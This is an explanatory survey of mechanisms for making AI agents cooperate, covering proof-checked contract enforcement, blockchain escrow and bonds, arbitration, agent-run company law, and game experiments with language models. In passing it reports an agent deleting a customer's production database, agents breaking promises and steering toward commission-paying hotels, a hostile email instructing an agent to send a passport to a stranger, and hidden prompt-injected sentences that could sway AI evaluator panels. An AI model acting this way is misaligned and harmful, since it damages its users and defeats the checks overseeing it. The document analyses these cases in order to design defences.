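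The agent runs inside an isolated environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the tools the contract allows. Before each use of a tool, the Airlock works out what the agent has to prove, and the agent submits a proof in a formal language. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the action only if the proof is correct. If the proof fails, the agent can fix it or try something else. Checking a proof is easy, even when finding one is hard.

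Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate the design with a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows only hotels with a rating of at least 7 out of 10, and lets the agent send the family's passport only to the consulate. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee. In their example, the agent behaves as follows:

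- It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock refuses because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for one and gets a 5, and when it asks again it gets the same recorded answer.
- It books another hotel, rated 8, for €900.
- It reads an email with a hostile instruction to send the passport to a stranger's address. The Airlock refuses because no proof can show that the address belongs to the consulate.
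- It asks for its fee while the visa is still pending and gets nothing. After the consulate grants the visa, the agent proves that it has met the contract's goal, and the Airlock pays the €300 without asking the family.

If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the €300 to the family. The contract therefore protects the client from the agency and also protects the agency from a client that refuses to pay for finished work.

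The Airlock checks only the effects of each action, so it doesn't need to detect the agency's conflict of interest or recognise the hostile email. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract's limits hold whatever the agent does, if the system meets certain assumptions. The agent's proof for each action must cover every situation consistent with what the agent can see, and any changes that might happen while the Airlock checks the proof, such as a new price. This gives the agent more freedom than a list of approved actions would. For example, it can divide the €2,000 among bookings however it likes, as long as it proves that each payment and its fees keep the total within the limit.

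The parties still have to trust the proof checker, the Airlock's software and the descriptions of what each tool can do. If a description leaves out a possible effect, a correct proof could allow an action that breaks the contract. The parties can verify which software the Airlock is running before they sign, so they don't have to trust whoever hosts it. They also have to state precisely what they want, because the Airlock will strictly enforce even a badly written contract.

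Quality is harder to write into a formal contract than a spending limit. For questions such as whether a hotel suits a family, the parties agree in advance on an "expert", which can be a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, and treat its verdict as true. A translation contract would need such an expert to judge the finished text. The seller would be paid only if the expert approved the text, but might learn to produce text that the expert approves and that is of little use to the buyer.

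Ciliberto and colleagues develop the system for one agent under one contract. In the translation deal, both agents can cheat, so binding only the seller's agent would not protect the seller from a buyer whose credits are about to expire. The Airlock would also have to take custody of the credits before work began and check that they would still be valid when the seller received them.

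## Escrow, bonds and dispute resolution

Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock pays an agent when a proof shows that it has met the contract, but someone still has to judge whether a translation is good. Escrow systems for agents are built around that judgement. How well they prevent cheating depends on how much each side has at stake and whether the judge is honest.

### One job through an escrow

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard escrow for agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Each job has a client that pays, a provider that does the work and an evaluator that judges it. A job for the $200 manual would run as follows.

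1. The buyer's agent creates a job with a description, an expiry time and the name of the evaluator. It can choose the seller now or later.
2. Once the two agents have agreed on a price, the buyer's agent deposits $200 in a smart contract. From then on it cannot take the money back on its own.
3. The seller's agent translates the manual and submits a reference to the finished file, such as its hash.
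4. The evaluator marks the job as completed or rejected. The smart contract then pays the seller, less any fees, or returns the $200 to the buyer.
5. If the evaluator has not decided by the expiry time, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

The deposit protects the seller from a buyer that won't pay, and the delay in releasing it protects the buyer from a seller that delivers nothing. The expiry rule returns the buyer's money if the seller disappears. But it also refunds the buyer if the seller delivered on time and the evaluator stayed silent, so the buyer may end up with both the translation and the $200. An evaluator can therefore help a dishonest buyer simply by not responding before the deadline. The standard also lets the buyer act as its own evaluator, which gives a seller little protection against a buyer it doesn't know. If the evaluator is independent, the seller can reduce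 the risk by showing the file only to the evaluator until the money arrives.

The evaluator's decision is final because the standard has no dispute stage. Users may also have to trust whoever runs the smart contract. In the sample code that Crapis and colleagues published, an administrator can replace the contract's code or, after the buyer has deposited a payment, set fees that take up to 100% of it. The sample also omits a check that the standard requires, in which the buyer's agent states the price it expects so that the seller can't raise it at the last moment. Other versions of the software could fix both problems.

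ERC-8183 is still a draft, and there is little evidence of its use. Mao and colleagues found limited deployment in early 2026, mainly on Virtuals, a platform for creating and trading AI agents where an earlier version of the design originated. They also report the designers' claim that agents on Virtuals had done over $3 million of business with one another. That figure is unaudited and covers deals made without escrow. It suggests that some owners will let their agents trade without escrow, but it isn't evidence that they would pay for it.

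### How large a bond has to be

A seller can also deposit a bond, which it loses if someone proves it cheated. Suppose an honest translation of the manual costs the seller $100 to produce and a worthless one costs nothing, so cheating saves the seller $100. Suppose also that the buyer has paid in advance, so the bond is all the seller can lose.

Call the gain from cheating *g*, the probability that someone proves it *q*, and the bond *B*. A cheat gains *g* and expects to lose *qB*, so cheating doesn't pay if

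*B* ≥ *g*/*q*.

If *g* is $100, the bond must be at least $125 when 80% of frauds are proven, and at least $500 when only 20% are.

Judges also make mistakes. If an honest seller loses its bond with probability *f*, its expected loss is *fB*. Cheating then raises the seller's expected loss by only (*q* − *f*)*B*, so the bond must be at least *g*/(*q* − *f*).

| Chance of catching a cheat (*q*) | Chance of punishing an honest seller (*f*) | Smallest bond | Honest seller's expected loss per job |
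|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | $125 | $0 |
| 80% | 10% | $143 | $14 |
| 50% | 10% | $250 | $25 |
| 20% | 0% | $500 | $0 |
| 20% | 10% | $1,000 | $100 |

In the last row, the honest seller expects to lose $100 per job, its entire profit on a $200 manual, so it would do better to leave the market. If judges are as likely to punish an honest seller as a cheat, no bond works. A larger bond can make up for a judge that misses many cheats, but it makes each wrongful finding more expensive.

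Escrow reduces the need for a separate bond, because a seller caught cheating also loses the payment. The total the seller can lose must be at least *g*/(*q* − *f*). With the figures in the second row, the $200 in escrow is more than the $143 required, so the seller needs no bond. But this raises an honest seller's expected loss from $14 to $20. The buyer could reduce this loss by paying $57 in advance and keeping $143 in escrow. If judges catch only 20% of cheats and never punish an honest seller, the total must be $500, so the seller would need a $300 bond in addition to the escrow.

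### Jobs that need the user's money first

Escrow cannot hold money that an agent needs to do its job. An agent that exchanges currency, for example, has to receive the user's dollars before it can return anything. For such jobs, *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which combines escrow with insurance.

In one example, a user wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. The $2 service fee goes into escrow as usual. An underwriter then offers to insure the $10 for a premium of $0.20 if the company behind the agent posts $1 as collateral. If both sides accept, the agent receives the $10 and later submits the bank's receipt to an evaluator. If the exchange fails for a reason the policy covers, the company can lose its collateral, and the underwriter pays the user's claim up to an agreed limit. If the company refuses to post collateral,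 the user can cancel or go ahead uninsured.

Insurance compensates the user but does little to deter theft. A company that stole the $10 would lose the $1 collateral and the $2 fee, and would still be $7 ahead unless the underwriter could recover the money or the company lost future business because of the theft.

Hua and colleagues, three of whom work for companies in this business, simulated 5,000 jobs with an average failure rate of 15%. When the underwriter charged only what it expected to pay out, users insured 45% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter became insolvent. At double that premium, users insured 13% of jobs and their losses fell by 24%. These losses exclude the premiums users paid.

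The simulation cannot show whether collateral makes companies more honest, because each company's chance of failure stayed the same whatever it posted. The number of failures fell by 12% to 23% because some companies refused to post collateral and their jobs never went ahead.

### Bribes, false identities and hidden instructions

Like the oracle that reports to a smart contract, an evaluator can take a bribe, so the bond formula applies to evaluators too. If the seller gains $100 by delivering a worthless translation and the chance of proving a bribe is 20%, the evaluator needs at least $500 at stake on this job, and more if it uses the same stake for many jobs at once. Somebody has to judge the evaluator, and that judge could also take a bribe.

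A buyer or seller that secretly owns the evaluator can control its rulings without bribing anyone. This is easier for buyers under ERC-8183, because the buyer's agent names the evaluator. In an online discussion of *ERC-8183*, a developer describes several defences. A waiting period and a minimum stake make disposable evaluators expensive. Assigning evaluators at random, with more weight for larger stakes, prevents the buyer from picking its own. An evaluator that keeps judging badly loses its stake, which has to be larger than its gain from corruption. Not all of these defences were in use. One evaluator service announced in the same discussion was still on a test network and required no stake.

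When judges are selected in proportion to stake, an attacker gains nothing by splitting its money among many identities. But an attacker with 30% of all the stake would still judge 30% of jobs. Panels that decide by majority reduce that share. If the system picks each member independently, the same attacker controls a panel of three about 22% of the time and a panel of five about 16% of the time. Panels help only while the attacker holds less than half the stake. Above half, a larger panel makes its control more likely.

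Panels also provide less protection if their members make the same mistakes. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn that a worker can use prompt injection to subvert the AI models that check its output. If a panel is five copies of one model, the worker could win all five votes with a single sentence hidden in the translation.

An evaluator's fee can bias it even without a bribe. In Crapis and colleagues' sample code, the evaluator receives its fee only if it approves the work, so one that rejects a bad translation earns nothing. The service on the test network switched to a fixed fee per evaluation, which removes this bias if the fee is due whatever the verdict.

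*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes releasing money based on cryptographic evidence instead of an evaluator's opinion. The evidence might be a verifiable record of a website's response, or a report from secure hardware that it ran a particular program. This works well when the agent's task is to buy something and an order receipt shows that it succeeded. For a translation, such evidence could show that a certain model processed all 40 pages, but not that a Brazilian engineer could follow the result.

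### Work that counts as accepted unless challenged

It is wasteful to pay someone to judge every job if most of the work is sound. Tomašev and colleagues suggest accepting work by default and judging it only if the buyer objects. They have not tested the scheme, which works as follows:

- The seller deposits a bond before it starts.
- After delivery, the buyer has a fixed period in which to challenge the work, and must deposit a matching bond to do so.
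- If the buyer doesn't challenge the work, it counts as successful and the seller receives its payment.
- If the buyer challenges the work and software cannot settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. The smart contract then releases or confiscates the money according to the ruling.

If an error is discovered after the period ends, the seller keeps the money, though its reputation suffers. Inaction therefore favours the seller, whereas under ERC-8183 it favours the buyer.

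The matching bond discourages false complaints, but it can also discourage true ones. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, calculate when a challenge is worthwhile. Suppose each side has a bond of *B*, the winner takes the loser's bond, and checking the work costs *c*. A challenger that wins with probability *p* expects to make *pB* − (1 − *p*)*B* − *c*. This is positive only if

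*p* > ½ + *c*/(2*B*).

If the bond is $125 and having a Portuguese speaker check the manual costs $25, a challenger must be more than 60% sure of winning to expect a profit. If the bond is $25 or less, a challenger makes no profit even if it is certain to win. The buyer has more reason to challenge if it can also recover its payment, but small jobs may still go unchecked.

If bonds stop nearly all cheating, people who check work in the hope of winning a cheat's bond will rarely win one, and they may stop checking. Cheats are then less likely to be caught, and cheating becomes profitable again. Somebody may therefore have to pay for checks that usually find nothing.

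Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this risk in simulations of Recourse, their system for compensating a customer whose data or online services an agent has damaged. The agent's operator deposits a bond, and the customer's claim stands unless someone challenges it. When customers inflated their claims and nobody challenged them, uncompensated losses were about five times as high as in the ordinary case. When colluding challengers could capture the dispute vote half the time, the false rejection rate reached 58%.

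### Arbitration at the speed of agents

Disputes that software can't settle need an arbitrator. Recourse can send them to Kleros, a blockchain service that selects jurors in proportion to the money they have staked. The losing side's deposit reimburses the winner for arbitration fees, which discourages frivolous disputes. Bindschaedler and colleagues used a simulated arbitrator in their trial because Kleros did not operate on their test network.

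Traditional arbitration bodies are adapting too. JAMS, an American provider, published rules for disputes involving AI systems in 2024. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued entirely in writing. A human arbitrator reviews each decision before it becomes final. A vote by anonymous jurors may reach only the money in the smart contract, but courts in most countries will enforce a conventional arbitration award against the loser's other assets.

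Humans review work more slowly than agents produce it. Suppose the seller's agent translates ten manuals an hour and each buyer has three days to challenge the work. At any time, 720 jobs are open and $144,000 of the seller's income is held in escrow. A shorter period would release the money sooner, but a buyer might not notice a mistake until an engineer had used the manual.

Recourse lets an agent keep working while earlier claims are open, as long as its operator's bond covers them all. In the simulations, a bond ten times the largest payout could cover eight simultaneous failures but not sixteen. Copies of the same agent may well fail together, for instance after a faulty update, so a shared bond is most likely to run out when many customers need it at once.

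Review by people can also cost more than the job. Reviewing a random sample and raising the stake can reduce that cost. If reviewers check one job in ten, the chances of catching a cheat and of punishing an honest seller are both a tenth as high, so the $143 stake from the earlier table has to rise to $1,429. An honest seller still expects to lose about $14 per job, because the larger stake offsets the less frequent reviews. But a single wrongful finding now costs it $1,429, which a small seller may not be able to afford.

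AI panels are faster and cheaper than people, but they can be manipulated by hidden instructions. A market could let an AI panel decide first and allow an appeal to a person. The person would see few cases, but the money would have to stay in escrow until the deadline for appeals passed.

### Reversing what an agent did

Undoing a harmful action can be better than paying compensation for it. Bindschaedler and colleagues cite an agent on Replit, a programming platform, that deleted a customer's production database in 2025. They distinguish actions an operator can reverse, such as a change to a file with saved versions, from those it can repair at a measurable cost, such as deleting too many records when a backup exists. Bonds suit the second kind. They recommend strict approval before an agent takes any action that could cause harm that is impossible to undo or price in advance, such as a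 leak of private data.

Recourse tries to repair the damage before it pays a claim. This reduces the payout and produces a record of what the customer has still lost. In one simulated database test, permission checks and ordinary recovery left 5,000 units of uncompensated harm, while Recourse left 2,470. More than half of that reduction, 1,332 units, came from stricter admission rules, which stopped some harmful actions from running. The other 1,198 units came from payouts.

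A centralised escrow with the same rules did equally well. The blockchain version also protects against an operator that refuses to pay, but it may be expensive. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that settling one claim could cost $278, compared with a maximum payout of $1,000. They assume transaction prices about 4,500 times those on their test network, so the real cost could be much lower.

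Reversing a payment is risky when the product is information. If the escrow service refunds the $200, the seller cannot take back every copy of the translation. A buyer that can easily reverse payments is as tempted to cheat as one that can avoid paying in the first place, so someone still needs to judge whether the complaint is fair.

### Which person an agent's contract binds

An escrow service can only move money it already holds, while a court can order payment from a wrongdoer's other assets. Agents are not legal persons, so the contracts they make have to bind someone else, usually the person or company they act for. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. A user therefore can't escape a deal just because their agent made it alone.

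It is harder to say who is bound when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a buyer's agent had a limit of $200 and agreed to pay $2,000. The buyer will argue that they never authorised the price, and the seller will argue that it reasonably believed they had. A signed record of the agent's limits, such as an AP2 mandate, would help a court decide.

Responsibility can also pass along a chain. If the seller's agent hires another agent to translate the diagrams and that agent does it badly, the buyer has no contract with the second agent's owner. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the buyer hold the seller responsible and that the seller then recover its loss from the subcontractor. This gives the seller a reason to check the subcontractor's work, but the seller bears the loss if the subcontractor has no money or its owner can't be traced.

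Hadfield and colleagues point out that existing law on injury, property and companies can hold people accountable for what agents do without giving the agents any rights. Courts matter more for large losses than for a dispute over a $200 manual. The threat of going to court also makes settling or accepting arbitration more attractive.

### Companies run by agents

Some governments are considering a legal form for businesses that AI agents run. Hadfield and colleagues describe one version, the "A-corp", which people would create and own but only agents would operate. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed legislation to create such companies, and the Argentine Congress was still considering it in late August 2026.

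Delaware, where many American companies are registered, has drafted a similar plan for an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* explains that an AIC could own property, take on obligations, and sue and be sued in its own name. Its single owner, a person or a company, would have to keep it funded, and the AIC would have to log its activities. In return, the owner would be protected from the AIC's liabilities.

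Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai, which has a commercial stake in the plan, argue in Fortune (2026) that giving an agent a legal identity gives people it harms a clear target for their claims. Legal identity could also help agents cooperate. Hadfield and colleagues note that others may be reluctant to deal with a business run by agents if they can't sue it for breach of contract.

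Delaware's draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware House of Representatives, 2026), would begin with a 30-month trial. Each applicant would have to show that it and its AIC had adequate capital, and that it could shut the agent down. It would also need a plan for meeting its obligations to trading partners if the trial ended early. A state committee could exempt participants from some regulations, but not from criminal law, consumer protection law or claims for damages. Disputes about an AIC's transactions under the trial would go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in business cases.

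The buyer of the manual would mainly gain a named defendant, a known court and some assurance that the defendant had money. The AIC's capital would work much like a bond. But if the seller's owner is liable for its agent today, the liability shield could leave the buyer worse off by limiting the buyer's claim to what the AIC owns. Hadfield and colleagues warn more generally that legal personhood could let people evade liability by shifting it to an agent. The change may be smaller than it sounds, because owners can already limit their liability through ordinary companies. The Next Web also cites a 2023 paper, co-written by Norm Ai's chief executive, which argued that the law in several states doesn't clearly stop an AI from running such a company.

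Jenkins (2026), a commentator on corporate law, asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of such companies from liability. He reports that another commentator, Ann Lipton, doubts whether the liability shield would work. According to The Innovation Attorney, in *Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company*, an agent's contract would bind the AIC only if the agent's compliance system could prove that the agent had acted within its authority. If the final law worked this way, a seller could do honest work and still lose its claim because the buyer kept poor records. Sellers would then want proof of authority, or money in escrow, before they started.

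The AIC is not yet law. In June 2026, Spotlight Delaware (2026) expected legislators to introduce the bill in 2027. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2026 Amendments to Delaware Corporate Laws* (2026) lists changes to the rules for corporations, partnerships, trusts and limited liability companies, but none that creates an AIC.

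## Experiments that change the rules and keep the models fixed

Researchers can test two steps of the argument for infrastructure by putting the same models into the same game under different rules. If agents fail to cooperate mainly because of their situation (step 1), better reasoning should not help them much. If infrastructure can change that situation (step 2), the same models should cooperate more once they can sign a contract or use a mediator.

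### Reasoning models in public goods games

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, play a public goods game once in a group of four. Each player could keep its money or put it into a shared project, which doubled the money and divided it equally among the four. A player got back only half of its own contribution, so keeping the money always paid more. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it worked through the decision in 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut contributions by more than half.

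Li and Shirado then compared models from the same company that do and don't reason at length before answering. The table shows how often each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma, without | Prisoner's dilemma, with | Public goods, without | Public goods, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 95 | 16 | 96 | 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96 | 3 | 100 | 2 |
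| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 3 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, standard and extended thinking | 100 | 96 | 99 | 93 |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in every pair, though only slightly for Claude. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning. How a company trains its models may therefore matter as much as whether they reason.

Defecting is the best choice for a selfish player in a single game, so o1's defection there was not a mistake. Its results are harder to defend over ten rounds, when the players knew only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but total earnings fell as the number of o1 agents rose. Users who compared agents within a mixed group would choose o1, but if enough of them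 did, they would all earn less.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, gave agents a simple institution that could have helped them cooperate. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without them. It then received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pool, which was multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally among the members. Members of the sanctioning group had another 20 tokens to spend on each other, and each token could either give another member 1 token or take 3 away. If everyone joined that group, contributed everything and sanctioned nobody, each agent would end the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributed.

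Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model without special training in reasoning, contributed 18.7 tokens on average and almost always joined the sanctioning group. Human players in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4 and joined the sanctioning group only 28% of the time. It earned 39.8 tokens per round, slightly less than it would have earned if nobody had contributed or sanctioned anyone. Another reasoning model, o3-mini at its highest setting, earned 37.0, though that figure comes from a single run. Fines probably caused these low earnings, since each one destroys 4 tokens in total.

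These results support the claim that more skill doesn't automatically bring more cooperation. They give weaker support to the idea that the situation causes failures to cooperate, because Llama and o1-mini faced the same situation and behaved very differently. They also show that agents may ignore an institution that would help them, since o1-mini could have joined the sanctioning group but stayed out.

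The difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models has largely disappeared in more recent versions, and both now defect in one-shot dilemmas. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text from reasoning models.

### How CoopEval works

CoopEval, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares several mechanisms on the same models and games. Such comparisons used to be difficult because researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, had to build an agent for each mechanism. It was therefore unclear what would count as the same agent under a different mechanism. Researchers can now use the same language model under each mechanism because it can read the new rules.

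The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues told each one to maximise its own points. The four social dilemmas included the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma and a three-player public goods game with the payoffs given in the shared glossary in the section on binding promises.

The fourth was a trust game. An investor has already given a business $1 and decides whether to add another $4. The business quadruples whatever it receives and decides, without seeing the investor's choice, whether to share the proceeds equally. If the investor adds the money and the business shares, each gets $10; if the business keeps everything instead, it gets $20 and the investor gets nothing. A wary investor therefore keeps the $4, and the business turns its $1 into $4 and keeps it.

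The prompts replaced the names of the games and actions with neutral labels to make models less likely to repeat textbook answers. Every combination of models played three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

Under repetition, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round and could see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each agent met a new partner every round. In one version, it saw the partner's recent games. In a fuller version, it also saw what that partner's earlier partners had done, and so on.

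For mediation and contracts, the agents had to find the terms themselves:

1. Each agent proposed a rule for the mediator, or a contract.
2. The agents voted for every proposal they approved of. The proposal with the most votes won, and chance decided ties.
3. Each agent chose whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract.
4. Agents that had not delegated chose their own actions. If a contract was in force, the software moved points between the players as it required.

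In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation. The experiment tests whether language models actually get there.

### What each mechanism achieved

Tewolde and colleagues use a scale from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation. The average without a mechanism was 0.072. Contracts raised it by 0.729, closing about 79% of the gap to full cooperation.

| Mechanism | Average | Share of shortfall closed | After simulated selection |
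|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | — | 0.021 |
| Reputation with the fuller history | 0.227 | 17% | Not calculated |
| Reputation with the partner's own history | 0.321 | 27% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 55% | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 67% | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 79% | 0.999 |

Contracts did much better than reputation, but the order of the mechanisms between them is less certain. The margin of error is ±0.141 for repetition and ±0.082 for mediation, so a rerun could easily reverse their order.

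Contracts and mediation benefited from the vote, because one good proposal was enough for the whole group. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as any other choice, whatever the others did. At least one proposal usually won everyone's approval, and agents nearly always accepted the winning contract. Without a vote, agents that each preferred a slightly different contract might not have agreed on one. The vote is therefore part of what the experiment tests, and contracts might do worse in a market without a way to choose among proposals.

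Some models had more trouble using mediation than contracts. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator would have produced a good outcome for them.

### Why reputation did poorly

The records in CoopEval were accurate, and no agent could change its name or buy a rating. Sybil attacks therefore can't explain the low scores for reputation.

One problem was that in the first round, before any model had a record, all the models except the two versions of Gemini defected 50% to 100% of the time in the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma. Those choices then went on their records. Models defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round, so early defection led to more defection.

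Models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. If cooperating doesn't make the next partner more likely to cooperate, an agent has little reason to protect its reputation.

The models also cooperated more when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable. They cooperated less when histories were longer. Both findings suggest that the models were not weighing the future value of a good reputation. In 58% of cases, they mentioned uncertainty about other players' intentions or actions in their written reasoning.

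Tewolde suggests that mechanisms differ in "strategic legibility", meaning how easily an agent can see what a mechanism changes and work out how to respond. An agent can read the new payments directly in a contract, but it has to interpret a record of past behaviour. He adds that the agents had no way to agree on a norm for judging past behaviour, so a reputation system with an explicit norm might do much better. People seem to find reputation easier. Tewolde and colleagues cite an experiment in which people tended to be more generous when someone other than the person they had helped would return the favour.

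### Selection among the models

Users tend to switch to whichever model works best for them. Tewolde and colleagues simulated this with replicator dynamics, a standard model of evolution. The six models began with equal shares of the population. At each of 1,000 steps, the simulation increased the share of models that earned more against the current mix and reduced the share of those that earned less.

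Small advantages grow quickly under this rule. At each step, the simulation multiplies each model's share by *e*^(0.1 × payoff), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. If one model earns 1 point more than another at every step, the ratio of its share to the other's grows by about 10.5% per step, and by a factor of about 148 over 50 steps.

Without a mechanism, selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that still cooperated fairly often, and the average fell from 0.072 to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated successfully also earned the most, and the average rose to nearly 1. Because partners changed every round under reputation, Tewolde and colleagues could not calculate what each model would earn against each of the others, so they did not run the simulation for that mechanism.

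This is good evidence that contracts can make cooperation advantageous. But the rise from 0.801 to 0.999 came from replacing some models with others, so infrastructure doesn't fully explain it. The simulation also reused results from the original games, so no model could adapt. A real market would attract developers who train agents to find weaknesses in the contract system, and CoopEval did not test such agents.

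### Contracts that agents write for themselves

Formal contracts between AI agents predate these experiments. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), Wyse, Bustos and colleagues describe earlier reinforcement learning work by Haupt and colleagues in which the form of the contract was fixed and agents bargained only over a number in it, such as the size of a payment. Yocum and colleagues applied this approach to the video game Minecraft in 2023, again with contracts that only adjusted the agents' rewards. Tewolde and colleagues say that some of Haupt and colleagues' contracts, unlike those in CoopEval, rule out inefficient equilibria, but note that the gains could be very unequal.

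Wyse and colleagues let language models write more of the contract. Two players cross a board of 16 red, blue and green squares, and each move uses up a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with 14 red chips and the other with 14 blue, and each also has two green. A player that reaches the far corner gets 20 points, plus 5 for every chip it has left. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's moves later, but without a contract they can break those promises.

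Each of six models played against a copy of itself on 80 boards. Before moving, the players had up to eight turns to negotiate a contract. In the most successful version, they agreed on which squares each would pay for, and another model turned the agreement into code. The software then made each payment automatically, and any player that had run out of the promised chips scored zero.

Without contracts, the models broke an average of 32% of their promises, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B. The two players together earned 77% of the maximum without contracts and 89% with coded contracts. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the corner 79% of the time with coded contracts and 61% without.

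Contracts in ordinary language did worse than no contract on those boards, with both players finishing only 46% of the time. A judge model reread the negotiation before each move and decided whether the agreement covered it. These contracts covered about as many squares as the coded ones, so their terms don't explain the worse result. Both kinds usually left some squares uncovered, which the players still had to trade for. Players with an ordinary-language contract made about half as many further deals, often because they believed the contract already gave them what they needed.

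On some boards, one player could reach the corner alone and the other couldn't. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's average reward by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. This is odd for agents that are supposed to be self-interested, because the stronger player can cross alone in six moves and finish with 70 points, so it should help only if it ends up with more than that. The weaker player gets nothing alone and could give something in return for help, but the models rarely found a deal that left both better off.

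A different kind of contract let players promise each other some of the points they earned for finishing. These contracts were often lopsided. On 39% of the unequal boards, only one player received any points from the other.

The study is small, with one run per board for every model except GPT-4.1. Qwen3-235B, which wrote the contracts, was also larger than some of the players, so part of their improvement could come from its help in drafting the terms. This is the problem with AI mediators described earlier.

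### Telling agents how alike they are

A platform could also try to encourage cooperation by publishing how similarly two agents tend to behave. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on nine models in the prisoner's dilemma. Each model saw a similarity score between 0% and 100% before it chose.

Suppose an agent believes that the other agent will make the same choice it does with probability *b*, and will otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*b*, and defecting is worth 1 because the other agent defects in either case. The agent should cooperate if *b* is above one half.

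Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theorists think an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will do. Causal decision theorists think it should ignore the connection, because its choice doesn't cause the other agent's, and defecting still yields 1 more whatever the other does.

Six of the nine models' choices roughly matched the calculation. These models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and had fully switched by somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, then stopped cooperating as the score rose further. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

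The source of the score had little effect on whether the models cooperated. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when the score compared only coin tosses or dice rolls. Two other models usually identified these scores as meaningless, but when the score was 100%, one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other did so two-thirds of the time.

When Kundu and colleagues calculated real similarity scores from the models' answers to test questions, the results depended heavily on the questions. Scores based on moral questions produced 0.728 on CoopEval's scale, while scores based on very hard academic questions produced only 0.016. When the models judged their own similarity, the results ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Kundu and colleagues conclude that similarity can compete with the best mechanisms in CoopEval. But they appear to compare results from one game, the prisoner's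 dilemma, with averages over four games. CoopEval's models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, so the comparison probably overstates how well similarity works.

A similarity score is also less secure than a contract because it leaves the payoffs unchanged. An agent like GPT-5.4 mini, which defects whatever the score, gets a payoff of 3 against any partner that trusts the score. A platform could also publish falsely high scores to make its customers' agents easier to exploit.

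### Replications and richer settings

The similarity study also partly replicates CoopEval. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time, including newer models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. But two researchers worked on both studies, so the replication isn't independent. No outside team appears to have repeated the full comparison of mechanisms with newer models, and none of these experiments includes the most capable models of late 2026.

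*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) extended the comparison to a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 to make and was worth 3 to an agent that needed it. Agents could talk freely, remember past partners, and take another agent's goods without delivering their own.

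Ng and Shen compared eight sets of rules across 200 rounds while adding up to 16 disruptive agents. Mediation performed best, ahead of contracts and reputation. They then attacked it with agents whose prompts they had improved over six versions. The most effective attack cut the honest agents' earnings by 13.3%, but trade continued.

This suggests that mediation can work outside small games and withstand some deliberate abuse. It also gives a reason to doubt that contracts will always work best. But DeepSeek-V3 is older than most of the models in CoopEval. The simulator also acted as the mediator and carried out the trades, whereas a real mediator would need custody of the goods.

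### What the tests take for granted

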